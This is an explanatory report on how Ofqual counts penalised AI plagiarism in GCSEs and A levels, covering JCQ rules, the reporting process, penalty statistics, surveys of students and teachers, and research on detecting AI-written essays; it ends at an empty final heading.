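# Ofqual's malpractice statistics and AI cheating in GCSEs and A levels

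## How a case of AI misuse comes to be counted

GCSEs are the subject qualifications that most students in England take at about 16. A levels follow at about 18 and are the usual route to university. An AS level is a smaller qualification that covers roughly the first year of an A level course. Most of the marks come from timed written exams. In some subjects, part of the grade comes from coursework, officially called non-examination assessment, which students do outside timed exams and often partly unsupervised. The coursework for A level history is an independently researched essay worth a fifth of the A level.

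Four exam boards set, mark and award these qualifications in England: AQA, Cambridge OCR, Pearson and WJEC. They share one set of rules on cheating, which they publish through their membership body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ). Ofqual, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation, regulates the boards. Each December it publishes the number of malpractice cases from the summer exams that ended in a penalty. *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains how Ofqual counts them. Malpractice is a breach of the rules that might undermine an assessment. The figures also include maladministration, which generally means mistakes or poor process without any intent to harm. Since summer 2024, the figures have included a separate line for plagiarism involving AI, with about 85 student cases in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

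Before any of those cases reached Ofqual, someone had to suspect the student, and an exam board had to hear of it and impose a penalty.

### What students may do with AI

JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, in force since 1 September 2026, allows students to consult AI tools when they research and plan coursework, and normally lets them use the internet without restriction. They must not copy AI output and claim it as their own. A student who uses a chatbot must name the tool, give the date it generated the content, and acknowledge the content's sources. The student must also keep the prompts and output in a form that nobody can edit, such as a screenshot, and submit them with the essay and a brief explanation of how the student used them. Students must not use AI translation tools to generate work for assessment. Some subjects also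 require formally supervised sessions, which are normally offline.

JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the exam boards' guidance for teachers, defines misuse as using AI without appropriate acknowledgement and submitting work that is not one's own. Its examples are broader than this definition. They include "incomplete or poor acknowledgement" as well as copying whole AI responses, so a student who wrote every sentence but credited a chatbot carelessly could be in breach. Writing just "ChatGPT" in the bibliography is not enough. Even if a student fully acknowledges the AI tool, teachers cannot reward them for meeting a marking criterion if the tool did the work. The Exams Office, a support organisation for school exams staff, lists a newer edition of the guidance, effective from September 2026.

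### Before and after the signature

Suppose a student called Hannah is writing her A level history essay on the fall of the Weimar Republic. She has a chatbot write two sections, edits them lightly and doesn't mention any AI tool in her references.

Hannah's history teacher will probably be the first to notice. JCQ expects teachers to know a student's general standard well enough to judge whether the student could have produced a piece of work, so the teacher would naturally compare the essay with what Hannah has written in class. JCQ also lists many warning signs, including American spelling, untraceable references, several conclusions in one essay, and typed work from a student who normally writes by hand. The teacher can question Hannah about her argument or run the essay through detection software, which uses the predictability of the wording to estimate how likely it is that AI produced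 the text. JCQ warns that these tools give lower scores to AI text that a student has edited, and that their accuracy varies with factors such as the writer's command of English. It suggests using more than one tool and treats the results as part of the evidence.

How the school must handle a suspicion depends on whether Hannah has signed a declaration that the work is her own. She should read that declaration and JCQ's *Information for candidates* (2026) before she starts the essay, but she signs only after she has finished it and handed it in for final assessment. On the current form she states, among other things, that the work "has clearly acknowledged any use of AI". Her teacher signs a separate declaration that the school took all reasonable steps, including steps against AI misuse, to make sure the work is solely hers. Pearson is adding a new AI declaration to its own forms, and under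 its *Updated non examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications*, a school that uses the old sheets for June 2027 commits malpractice.

If the teacher spots the problem before Hannah signs, the school does not have to report it to the exam board. JCQ's *Suspected Malpractice Policies and Procedures* (2025) exempts offences in the content of coursework, including AI misuse, and the school handles these under its own policy. JCQ's AI guidance goes further and tells teachers not to refer such work to the board for a decision. The school must not accept work that is not Hannah's, and it records a mark of zero if it cannot confirm that she wrote the essay. Because no board has imposed a penalty, the case does not appear in Ofqual's statistics. Schools must still report staff malpractice and breaches of assessment conditions, such as having unauthorised notes, whether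 or not the student has signed.

Ofqual describes the duty more broadly. It says schools and colleges must "report all incidents of malpractice to the relevant exam boards", and it mentions no exemption. JCQ's coursework instructions are inconsistent on this point. One passage tells schools to inform the board immediately of any suspected incident, and another tells them to contact the board's malpractice team if suspected malpractice prevents them from authenticating the work. But the instructions also say there is "no requirement to report" an irregularity that the school finds before the student signs.

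Schools almost certainly follow the specific rule. JCQ's malpractice procedures for 2025–26 state it twice, the coursework instructions for 2026–27 repeat it, and Pearson's *Exams Malpractice* page gives schools the same advice. Ofqual's sentence is a reasonable summary of the general duty, but taken literally it implies that every incident a school finds is reported to a board, which is wrong for AI misuse in coursework.

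### From the report to the decision

Suppose that Hannah had already signed when her teacher became suspicious. The head of the school must report the case to the board on a form called JCQ/M1. Failing to report it is malpractice, and so is withdrawing Hannah from the qualification once the school has identified a problem. The board controls the investigation but usually asks the head, or a senior colleague with no connection to the history department, to collect the evidence. This consists of the essay, a signed statement from the teacher, one from Hannah if she chooses to give it, any results from detection software, and details of what the school told students about the rules. Hannah has the right to know the evidence against her and to answer it in writing.

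A board can also find a case itself. Teachers mark history coursework, and the school then sends a sample to a moderator, who checks the marking against the board's standard. Moderators must report suspected malpractice, but moderation is meant to keep marking consistent, and Hannah's essay may not be in the sample.

The anonymised cases in JCQ's guidance give some idea of how else boards come across AI misuse:

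- An OCR moderator noticed missing references in coursework for an enterprise and marketing course. Turnitin, a text-checking service, then picked out two students.
- Pearson found unreferenced AI text in an Extended Project, a separate research qualification, during a regular review of work for AI misuse.
- An AQA examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language in a typed GCSE religious studies exam. The school had failed to disable internet access on the student's word processor.
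- WJEC ran its own detection tool on criminology work after a teacher had raised a suspicion.

So the boards do carry out checks of their own, though these examples give no idea of how many essays they check.

Where the evidence is clear and nobody appears to contest it, one member of the board's staff can find malpractice proven and impose a penalty. The school then has 14 days to ask the board's Malpractice Committee to consider the case afresh. Other cases go directly to the committee. The committee may be a panel or a single named official, but it must be independent of the people who investigated. It decides from the documents, and neither Hannah nor her head teacher may attend. JCQ sets the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities, so the committee must think it more likely than not that the malpractice occurred.

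Boards can meet that standard without a confession. In the religious studies case, AQA removed the marks even though the student denied using AI. Its evidence included the examiner's concerns and a high score from detection software. However, the students admitted using an AI tool in four of the six cases JCQ describes. JCQ picked the six cases as illustrations, so the proportion may not be typical.

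If the evidence is inconclusive, a board may still refuse to accept a piece of work to protect the qualification. JCQ does not list this among its penalties, so such a case would presumably not be included in Ofqual's count. Hannah's head teacher can appeal against a penalty on her behalf, normally within 14 days. Hannah cannot appeal herself unless she is a private candidate, someone the school enters for the exam but does not teach in that subject.

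### The penalties

JCQ has nine numbered penalties for students. Both JCQ and Ofqual group them into three types.

| Penalty type | Effect | JCQ's guide for plagiarism, including from AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Further malpractice within a set period may bring specified penalties | A minor amount of plagiarism, or poor referencing in places |
| Loss of marks | The student loses the marks for a section, component or unit but can still get a grade | Plagiarism from a source that the student acknowledged, or a minor amount from one that the student did not |
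| Loss of aggregation or certification opportunity | Disqualification from a unit or from one or more qualifications, sometimes with a ban on entering future exams | Plagiarism from an unacknowledged source, or copied text that forms the substance of the work even though the student acknowledged the source |

Aggregation is adding up marks into a final grade, and certification is awarding the qualification. The guide leaves the boards considerable discretion. They might treat Hannah's two sections as a "minor amount" from an unacknowledged source, which points to a loss of marks, or simply as plagiarism from such a source, which points to disqualification. The committee considers the least severe penalty first and takes account of mitigation.

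AQA has dealt with two similar history essays. One student said they had used ChatGPT to produce a guideline and accidentally handed it in instead of their own essay. AQA disqualified that student from the A level. The other student admitted using ChatGPT to improve existing passages and create new ones, and lost all their coursework marks. Hannah's conduct is closer to the second student's, so this example assumes that she loses hers too. The choice of penalty doesn't affect Ofqual's total, because a warning counts the same as a disqualification.

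### What goes into Ofqual's figures

Each autumn the boards send Ofqual their malpractice data. Every case has an identifier, and Ofqual counts the distinct identifiers, so Hannah's essay adds one case however many penalties she receives. If she and a friend had colluded, that should also count as one case, but if a classmate had misused AI independently, the board should record two. A case can appear in more than one row of a table. JCQ treats a false declaration of authenticity as a separate offence, so if the board recorded that as well as plagiarism, Hannah's case would appear under both offences but only once in the total.

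Several other rules limit what gets in:

- **Penalties only.** Ofqual leaves out cases in which the board imposed no penalty.
- **Summer exams in England only.** The figures cover AS levels, A levels and full-course GCSEs. The Extended Project and the enterprise and marketing course in JCQ's examples fall outside them.
- **A November cut-off.** For summer 2025 the date was 12 November, a month before publication. Boards no longer update the previous year's figures, so a case that they decide late will normally stay out. The loss is small: leaving aside cases that ended without a penalty, 1.6% of reported cases were still open at the cut-off.
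- **Rounding to the nearest 5.** A published figure of 100 stands for anything from 98 to 102 cases. Ofqual shows one to four cases as "fewer than 5".

Ofqual compares the exam boards' data over time and sends summaries back to the boards to check, but it does not guarantee that the data are correct.

Until 2024, all plagiarism went into a single category, labelled "Plagiarism unacknowledged copying from published sources including the internet incomplete referencing". This included AI misuse along with copying from books, websites and other sources. Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2024) accompanied the first figures to split the category into plagiarism with and without the misuse of AI. Any AI plagiarism cases from summer 2023, the first exam season after the release of ChatGPT, are therefore included in that year's plagiarism total and cannot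 be identified from the published figures.

The split applies only to plagiarism. A student who uses a chatbot on a phone in the exam hall also breaks the rule against unauthorised devices, and a board could record the case under that offence alone. In the religious studies case, AQA found both a breach of exam conditions and the use of AI to produce answers. The offences a board enters in its data determine whether a case like that appears on Ofqual's AI line.

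## What the penalty counts show

Ofqual published the latest figures, for summer 2025, on 11 December 2025. As of 5 December 2026, it had not released those for summer 2026. The numbers below come from Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). A dash marks a year with no count in that release.

| Summer exams in England | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student cases that ended in a penalty | 4,090 | 4,880 | 5,155 | 5,025 |
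| Share in which plagiarism was the only offence | 2.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| AI plagiarism cases | – | – | 85 | 100 |
| Phone cases | – | – | 2,140 | 2,225 |

AI plagiarism cases rose from 85 in 2024 to 100 in 2025, or from 1.7% to 2.0% of student malpractice cases. The increase is small, and because the counts are rounded, it could be anywhere from 11 to 19 cases. Student malpractice as a whole fell by 2.5%. In 2025, 4,735 students received a penalty for malpractice of any kind, about 0.3% of the 1,376,480 who took GCSEs, AS levels or A levels.

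Ofqual does not publish the number of cases in each subject or component, so the release does not show how many of the 100 AI cases arose in coursework and how many in exams.

Ofqual has revised its total for 2024. Its *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2024) gave 5,190 student cases, 35 more than the current figure. That edition included short-course GCSEs, which are smaller than full GCSEs, and Ofqual removed them from every year in the 2025 release. This also reduced the total for 2023 from 4,900 to 4,880. The number of AI cases in 2024 stayed at 85.

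### AI's growing share of plagiarism

AI's share of student plagiarism cases rose from 55.4% in 2024 to 75.0% in 2025, mostly because there were fewer cases of other plagiarism.

The total number of plagiarism cases is not published, but it can be estimated from the published percentages. The 85 AI cases in 2024 were 55.4% of plagiarism cases, which gives a total of about 155. The 100 AI cases in 2025 were 75.0%, which gives about 135. Subtracting the AI cases leaves about 70 cases of other plagiarism in 2024 and about 35 in 2025. The estimated total for 2025 is slightly higher than the figure in the table's plagiarism row because that row leaves out cases that also involved another offence.

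AI cases rose by about 15, while other plagiarism cases roughly halved. If other plagiarism had stayed at 70 cases, AI's share of all plagiarism cases would have reached only about 59%. If AI cases had stayed at 85 and other plagiarism had still halved, AI's share would have risen to about 71%.

Ofqual does not explain the fall in other plagiarism. Some students who would once have copied from a website may now ask a chatbot. Exam boards may have become more willing to classify a doubtful case as AI misuse. Because the numbers are small, a change of practice at one board could account for much of the difference.

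In 2023, Ofqual did not yet separate AI from other plagiarism, but its figures still give an upper limit. Plagiarism was the only offence in 1.8% of that summer's 4,880 student cases, so the boards penalised at most about 90 cases of AI plagiarism, apart from any they recorded alongside another offence. The true number was probably far lower, because there were already about 85 plagiarism cases in summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The total barely rose in 2023, the first exam season with chatbots, then jumped to about 155 in 2024.

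### Penalties for plagiarism

Ofqual publishes the penalties for plagiarism as a whole and does not show AI cases separately.

| Penalty for plagiarism | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37.6% | 36.0% |
| Loss of marks | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| Loss of aggregation or certification opportunity | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| More than one type of penalty | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Loss of marks, the penalty Hannah received in the earlier example, was the most common outcome in both years. The most severe type of penalty, which includes disqualification, rose from about 20 cases to about 27, based on the derived totals. This increase doesn't establish that boards are getting tougher on AI, because the roughly 35 plagiarism cases without AI in 2025 could account for all of the roughly 27 severe penalties.

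In 2025, exam boards gave only a warning in 36.0% of plagiarism cases, compared with 20.1% of phone cases.

### What counts as a phone case

Phones are by far the largest category of student malpractice. They featured in 44.3% of student cases in 2025, and Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026) notes that they have been the most common category in every exam year since 2018. Of the 2,225 phone cases in 2025, 545 led to disqualification.

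The offence is bringing a phone or other communication device, including a smartwatch, into the exam room. A board does not have to show that the student used it, so a student who forgot to hand in a phone can appear in the same category as one who looked up answers. Ordinary watches, banned from the exam room since September 2021, come under "other unauthorised materials".

Ofqual doesn't publish what students did with their devices, so the phone figures don't show how many used AI in an exam. If 5% of the 2,225 cases had involved a chatbot, that would be about 110 cases, more than all the AI plagiarism that Ofqual recorded that summer. But the true proportion could just as well be close to zero.

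### Vocational qualifications

Ofqual recorded more than three times as many AI cases in vocational and technical courses as in GCSEs and A levels. *Malpractice in vocational and technical qualifications* (Ofqual, 2026) covers 2024–25. Its main group is performance table qualifications, which count in the government's performance tables for schools and colleges. These had 320 AI plagiarism cases, 26.6% of their 1,195 student malpractice cases. AI accounted for 77.2% of their plagiarism cases, close to the 75.0% in GCSEs and A levels. FE Week (2026) put total plagiarism cases at 420, but Ofqual's percentages imply about 410.

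The numbers of students and courses also differ, so rates give a fairer comparison than raw counts. Performance table qualifications had 320 AI cases for 719,830 certificates, or about 44 per 100,000. GCSEs, AS levels and A levels had 100 cases for 1,376,480 students, or about 7 per 100,000. On this rough measure, AI cases were about six times as frequent in the vocational courses.

Ofqual warns against comparing cases directly with certificates, because one case can involve several students or qualifications. There are other problems with this comparison:

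- **Certificates are not students.** One student can earn several certificates, and most GCSE students take many subjects. Counting GCSE and A level certificates would make the rate in those qualifications even lower.
- **The two denominators treat failure differently.** The certificate figure includes only students who achieved a grade that earns a certificate. The GCSE and A level figure also includes students who got an unclassified result or were absent.
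- **The periods don't match.** Vocational cases run from September to August and certificates from October to September, while the GCSE and A level figures cover one summer exam season.

None of this seems likely to explain a sixfold gap by itself. A more plausible reason is that the vocational courses give students more chances to misuse AI. Ofqual's figures for types of assessment give this some support, although they cover all student malpractice, not just AI.

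| Student cases in performance table qualifications | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All student cases | 1,345 | 1,220 | 1,195 |
| Plagiarism | 4.8% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| Breach of examination rules and regulations | 24.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Internal assessments | 85 | 340 | 355 |
| External assessments | 1,260 | 875 | 845 |
| Performance tasks | 480 | 665 | 725 |
| Paper exams | 575 | 525 | 455 |
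| Online exams | 280 | 30 | 20 |

In 2024–25, 725 student cases (60.5%) came from performance tasks, which are any assessments other than written or online exams. Only 355 cases came from internal assessments, which the school or college sets or marks, so at least 370 must have come from performance tasks that the awarding organisation (Ofqual's wider term for an exam board) both set and marked. An outside examiner marks the work in those tasks, whereas the board's moderator sees only a sample of A level history coursework. Outside marking may make AI misuse easier to catch in vocational courses, but the release does not include the number of the 320 AI cases that came from these tasks.

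Functional Skills qualifications, which cover practical English, maths and digital skills, had 50 AI plagiarism cases, making up 92.7% of their plagiarism cases but only 3.7% of their 1,385 student cases. Fewer than five student cases of any kind came from performance tasks, so more than 40 of the 50 AI cases must have arisen in exams. Most Functional Skills cases were in online exams. AI plagiarism is evidently not confined to coursework, at least in these qualifications. A third group, other general qualifications outside the performance tables, had only about five AI cases.

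### Did vocational plagiarism really surge?

Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, plagiarism rose from 4.8% to 29.7% of student cases in performance table qualifications, while breaches of examination rules fell from 24.2% to 2.3%. Plagiarism cases rose by about 300 and rule breaches fell by about the same number, so awarding organisations may simply have moved similar cases from one category to the other.

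Other figures in the release make it less likely that the same sort of case was just given a new label. In 2022–23, 78.0% of rule breaches led to a warning. A year later, only 16.0% of plagiarism cases did, and 46.3% led to a loss of aggregation or certification opportunity. If those were relabelled rule breaches, awarding organisations must also have become much harsher. Cases in internal assessments also rose from 85 to 340, while cases in online exams fell from 280 to 30. Most likely, many minor incidents in online exams disappeared from the figures and more serious plagiarism cases in other assessments appeared.

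The Functional Skills figures show what relabelling might look like. In 2024–25, rule breaches fell from 52.3% to 35.5% of student cases, while "failing to abide by the conditions of supervision" rose from 3.8% to 34.6%. Most rule breaches led to a warning or a loss of marks the year before, but almost none did in 2024–25, when students who broke the supervision conditions received those milder penalties. It looks very much as though the less serious cases were moved into a different category.

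For performance table qualifications, the awarding organisations could have changed how they record both offences and assessment types, but this has not been established. The list of qualifications also changes from year to year, so a course with many online exams may have dropped out.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase either. In 2024–25 there were more than 90 plagiarism cases that did not involve AI, compared with 65 or so plagiarism cases of every kind in 2022–23. Ofqual gives no AI figure for 2023–24, when most of the increase happened, because awarding organisations only began reporting AI plagiarism separately in May 2024.

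### Wales and Scotland

Wales also has GCSEs and A levels but publishes its own figures. Qualifications Wales' *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level in Wales* (2024) reports 275 penalties for students in summer 2024, 34.2% for phones. These are penalties, not cases, so they are not directly comparable with Ofqual's figures. The report's key points do not include a number for AI.

Scotland has different qualifications, mainly National 5s, Highers and Advanced Highers, and it does publish AI figures. Qualifications Scotland's *National Qualifications 2025* (2026) records 211 instances of malpractice in 2025, including 69 plagiarism cases, of which 44 involved AI. In 2024, 51 of 92 plagiarism cases involved AI. The number of AI cases fell, but their share of plagiarism cases rose from 55% to 64% because other plagiarism fell faster.

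AI plagiarism made up 21% of Scottish malpractice in 2025, compared with 2% in England's GCSEs and A levels. This is partly because Scotland penalised only 47 students for phones that year, but AI cases also seem more common per student in Scotland. According to *Malpractice in school data reveals use of AI to generate answers*, a PA report in the Inverness Courier, almost 129,000 learners attempted the Scottish qualifications in 2023–24. The 51 AI cases amount to about 40 per 100,000 learners, compared with about 6 per 100,000 students in England in summer 2024. Differences in coursework, detection and recording could all contribute to this gap.

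The Scottish figure for 2024 is also in some doubt. Qualifications Scotland gives 51 AI cases out of 92 plagiarism cases, but the Inverness Courier gave 31 out of the same total. Qualifications Scotland does not explain the difference. Its 51 is better to use because it is the more recent official figure, but if 31 were correct, AI cases in Scotland would have risen in 2025 instead of falling.

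## What surveys and detection tests say about the cases not counted

Ofqual cautions in its vocational release that the data "may not reflect the full extent of malpractice", because some malpractice goes undiscovered and some investigations end without enough evidence. The same caution applies to the 100 AI cases from summer 2025, because the GCSE and A level figures also count only penalties.

The penalty count probably misses most AI misuse in coursework, which is rarely easy to detect. It can still be a fair guide to offences that are hard to hide. If a phone rings in an exam hall, for example, the invigilator has immediate evidence of the offence.

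### How misuse stays out of the figures

Often nobody suspects that a pupil has used AI. The teacher sees only the finished text. In a Schools Week article, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham (2026), lists the signs that teachers now look for: uncharacteristic writing, an unexpected rise in quality, and coursework much longer than the teacher anticipated. An essay with none of these signs will probably pass without question.

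A teacher may also suspect misuse but have no proof. The exam board has to find that misuse is more likely than not, and an unusually polished paragraph may not be enough if the student denies it. Ofqual's release does not show how many suspicions the boards investigated and dropped.

Schools handle other cases internally, because teachers do not have to report AI misuse that they find before the student signs the declaration. In *What's next for English assessment?*, Quigley (2025) mentions two teacher friends who, within a fortnight, had to speak to A level students about trying to hide their use of AI in coursework. This is only an anecdote, and Quigley does not say when the students signed. If they had not yet signed, they could have rewritten their essays without the cases appearing in any statistics.

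Some misuse does lead to a penalty but appears only under another offence, such as having a phone in the exam room.

The lack of a breakdown by subject makes the total hard to interpret, though it doesn't hide any cases. Many GCSEs have no coursework, so a rate across all 1.4 million students is a poor guide to A level history, where students have much more opportunity to cheat.

### What 100 cases could mean

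The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = students submitting coursework × share who misuse AI × chance that misuse ends in a penalty

Ofqual publishes the number of penalties for AI misuse, which depends on two unknowns, the share of students who misuse AI and the chance that a board penalises them. A low count could mean that few students misuse AI or that few of those who do are caught.

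A level history and the three A level English subjects (literature, language, and the combined course) are a useful test because all four include extended writing that students do largely unsupervised. The calculation below assumes that these subjects had 90,000 entries in England in summer 2025, a round figure, and that all 100 AI cases came from them.

| Assumed share who misuse AI | Pieces of coursework affected | Highest possible chance of a penalty |
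|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 11.1%, or 1 in 9 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 2.2%, or 1 in 45 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 0.6%, or 1 in 180 |

The chances in the last column are upper bounds. Some of the 100 cases surely came from GCSEs, other A levels or exams, and each of those lowers the chance for these four subjects. If only half came from these subjects, the chance at 5% misuse would be 1 in 90.

The exact number of entries has little effect on the chance. At 5% misuse, the chance would be 2.5% with 80,000 entries instead of 90,000, and 2.0% with 100,000.

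This calculation indicates scale and is not a measured rate. Ofqual warns against dividing malpractice cases by component entries, since one case can cover several students or components. A student who takes both history and English literature also appears twice in the 90,000. The first problem is probably small, since Ofqual reports that 92.2% of student cases in vocational performance table qualifications in 2024–25 involved only one student. Neither problem could raise 1 in 45 to anything near 1 in 2.

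By the same formula, if boards penalised half of all AI misuse in these four subjects, only about 200 of the 90,000 pieces involved it, or 0.2%. The count can include most AI misuse only if misuse is about that rare.

The rise from 85 cases in 2024 to 100 in 2025 is just as ambiguous. If 4,500 students misused AI in 2024, their chance of a penalty was 1.9%. If misuse then grew by half, to 6,750 students, the 100 cases in 2025 would mean the chance fell to 1.5%. A drop of about a fifth in the chance of a penalty would therefore make a 50% increase in misuse appear as an 18% increase in cases. Because Ofqual rounds its counts, the necessary drop could be anywhere from 18% to 25%.

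The published figures are also consistent with a fall in misuse. If misuse fell by 10% while teachers and exam boards became about 30% better at catching it, the count would still rise from 85 to 100.

### What pupils report

Surveys can reach students whom no teacher suspected. But most cover schoolwork in general, and much of the AI use they record is allowed.

*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a survey for the BBC by the polling company Survation, which interviewed 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 online in July 2026 and weighted the results by age, sex and region. Just over half (51%) had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. The 51% would include a student who asked a chatbot to explain the Weimar constitution and then wrote an essay unaided, which the exam boards' rules permit. The question also combines coursework with homework, so the figure does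 not show how common cheating is in either.

A survey question from the National Literacy Trust, a charity, comes closer to measuring the cases not counted. More than 60,000 people aged 13 to 18 took part in early 2025, including 32,757 who used generative AI. The charity's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) found that 25.1% admitted "just copying" the output when they used AI for homework, up from 20.9% in 2024. Almost half (48.9%) said they usually added their own thoughts.

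The increase in copying may be smaller than it looks, because the share of teenagers who used generative AI fell from 77.1% in 2024 to 66.5% in 2025. If the copying figures refer only to AI users, copiers made up about 16% of all teenagers in 2024 and 17% in 2025. The teenagers who stopped using AI may have been those least inclined to copy from it. The National Literacy Trust's *Annual Literacy Survey* found that use had risen again by early 2026, to 79.0% of 13- to 18-year-olds.

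Even so, copying in homework is weak evidence of copying in coursework. Homework usually doesn't count towards a grade, and a student who copies a worksheet might be far more careful with an essay worth a fifth of an A level. But the temptation to copy is also greater when marks are at stake, so copying could be more or less common in coursework than in homework.

Survey answers are also hard to interpret because teenagers disagree about what counts as cheating. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) covers almost 4,000 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK. Only 44% thought it was cheating to have AI complete all of their homework, while almost one in five thought even asking it for tips was cheating. Asking teenagers whether they had "cheated with AI" would therefore miss some who had AI do all their homework and include some who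 had broken no rule. Only 15% said they had received enough guidance.

In the same research, students were set a simple written exercise, and 72% of those given the option of using AI declined. This is some encouraging evidence of restraint, but students may be more tempted to use AI for a long essay due the next morning than for a simple exercise in front of researchers.

Tomescu (2025), in *Teaching the AI-native generation*, describes an earlier Oxford University Press survey that asked 2,000 students about other pupils. Educate Magazine's *Pupils unable to spot AI* reports that 48% were concerned that people in their year were secretly using AI for schoolwork, and 47% worried that teachers could not spot it. These answers measure suspicion rather than the number of pupils using AI, since many students could be worried about the same few people.

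None of these surveys measures the share of students who handed in undeclared AI work for a GCSE or A level, which is the figure required for the formula. The nearest substitute comes from universities. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found in its *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) that 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into it. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) gives the sample as 1,054 full-time undergraduates.

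The gap between 94% and 12% is a good reason not to treat all AI use as misuse. The 12% may also include students who had permission or acknowledged the text. If 12% of A level students had misused AI in the four subjects above, about 10,800 pieces of coursework would have been affected, and the chance of a penalty would have been below 1%.

### What teachers report

Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys teachers daily, has asked since 2023 about students using an AI tool without permission. The share of secondary teachers who reported this rose from 15% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 58% in 2026, according to its *Neurodivergent teachers, cheating with AI, devices in schools* (2026).

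These are percentages of teachers, and one student is enough for a teacher to answer yes. The results by subject suggest that homework accounts for many of the reports. In 2026, 61% of maths teachers reported unauthorised use, close to the figures of around 65% in English and humanities. Maths has no coursework at GCSE or A level, so what those teachers saw was very unlikely to be the kind of case that Ofqual counts as AI plagiarism.

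In a survey for Ofqual in November and December 2025, YouGov asked 512 teachers and 218 school leaders whether they were confident that GCSE and A level malpractice gets reported as it should. Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026) shows that 59% of teachers agreed that they were confident and 13% disagreed. Among the leaders, who included deputy and assistant heads as well as head teachers, 77% agreed.

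Teachers are usually the ones who notice cases, but heads are responsible for reporting them to the boards. The gap could mean that some suspicions never reach the head, or equally that teachers see less of what happens after they pass a concern on. The question covers every kind of malpractice, from phones to staff misconduct, so the answers don't establish how well schools report AI misuse.

### Where surveys and counts disagree

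The number of students whose cases ended in a penalty, 100, is consistent with 51% of teenagers using AI for schoolwork, but it conflicts with estimates of copying. If about one in six teenagers copies AI output for homework, and only a fifth of them do the same in coursework, about 3% of coursework would contain copied AI text. That is about 3,000 of 90,000 pieces, at least 30 times the number of penalties.

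The trends also differ. Between 2024 and 2025, AI cases rose by 18%, while the share of secondary teachers who reported unauthorised use rose by more than a third, from 35% to 48%. Among undergraduates, the share who put AI text into assessed work rose from 3% to 8%. These surveys cover different people and different work, so they can't establish the true growth rate for coursework, but they make it risky to assume that misuse rose as little as penalties did.

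Penalties probably cover only a small fraction of AI misuse in coursework, perhaps a few per cent at most, though that figure is a guess. A large majority of students could still be honest. If 5% of coursework involved misuse, 19 out of 20 pieces would be the students' own, and the chance of a penalty for misuse would still be tiny.

### Can teachers recognise AI text?

Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading ran the best-known test, published in 2024 as *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They invented student identities and submitted 33 pieces of work written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a grade classification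 higher than real students' work.

Because there were only 33 submissions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. The study cannot give a false accusation rate, because the researchers could not know which of the real students had also used AI. The markers were also in a weaker position than Hannah's teacher, who has read her work for months and can ask her about it.

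If 5% of students misused AI and A level teachers noticed it as rarely as the Reading markers did, the teachers would still have suspected about 270 of the 4,500 pieces affected. Boards imposed at most 100 penalties for these subjects. Teachers' failure to notice AI could therefore explain most of the missing cases, and unproven suspicions and cases settled in school could explain the rest.

In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues asked 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced teachers to distinguish essays by secondary school students from essays by ChatGPT. Neither group could do so reliably, and both were overconfident. The experienced teachers missed roughly six in ten AI essays and wrongly attributed about a quarter of the students' essays to AI.

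If 20 of 100 essays were written by AI, a teacher with these error rates would correctly suspect eight and wrongly suspect 20, so most of the accusations would be false. If only five were written by AI, the teacher would correctly suspect two and wrongly suspect about 24. The teachers in the experiment did not know the writers, so a student's own teacher should do better, but nobody has measured how much better in GCSE or A level coursework.

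Practice with AI seems to help people detect it. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Teachers who use AI a great deal might be better at spotting it than the earlier results suggest. But no history department has a panel of five such readers, and the study tested professional articles rather than teenagers' essays.

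### Can software do better?

Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven early AI-detection tools in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, the tools wrongly classified 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but they were far more accurate on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. A tool's accuracy with one group of students therefore may not carry over to another.

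Newer detectors are much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on human and AI passages from several genres. The best commercial detector had error rates close to zero on longer passages, while the open-source model performed poorly, so a school's results would depend heavily on which one it used.

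Josh Fleming, director of strategy at the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, said in November 2026 that detection software was not reliable enough for disciplinary use, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. The exam boards, by contrast, accept detection results as one part of the evidence.

Accuracy in laboratory tests does not make a detector fair to use, partly because most of the tests compare text that is entirely human with text that is entirely AI. Hannah's essay has two lightly edited AI sections among pages she wrote herself, and a board could not tell from a single score for the whole essay which parts to discount.

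If 5% of students had misused AI, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of honest work would flag about 850 honest pieces among the 90,000. That is more than eight times the number of AI cases that boards penalised in all of summer 2025.

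## How Ofqual and others read the figures, and what followed

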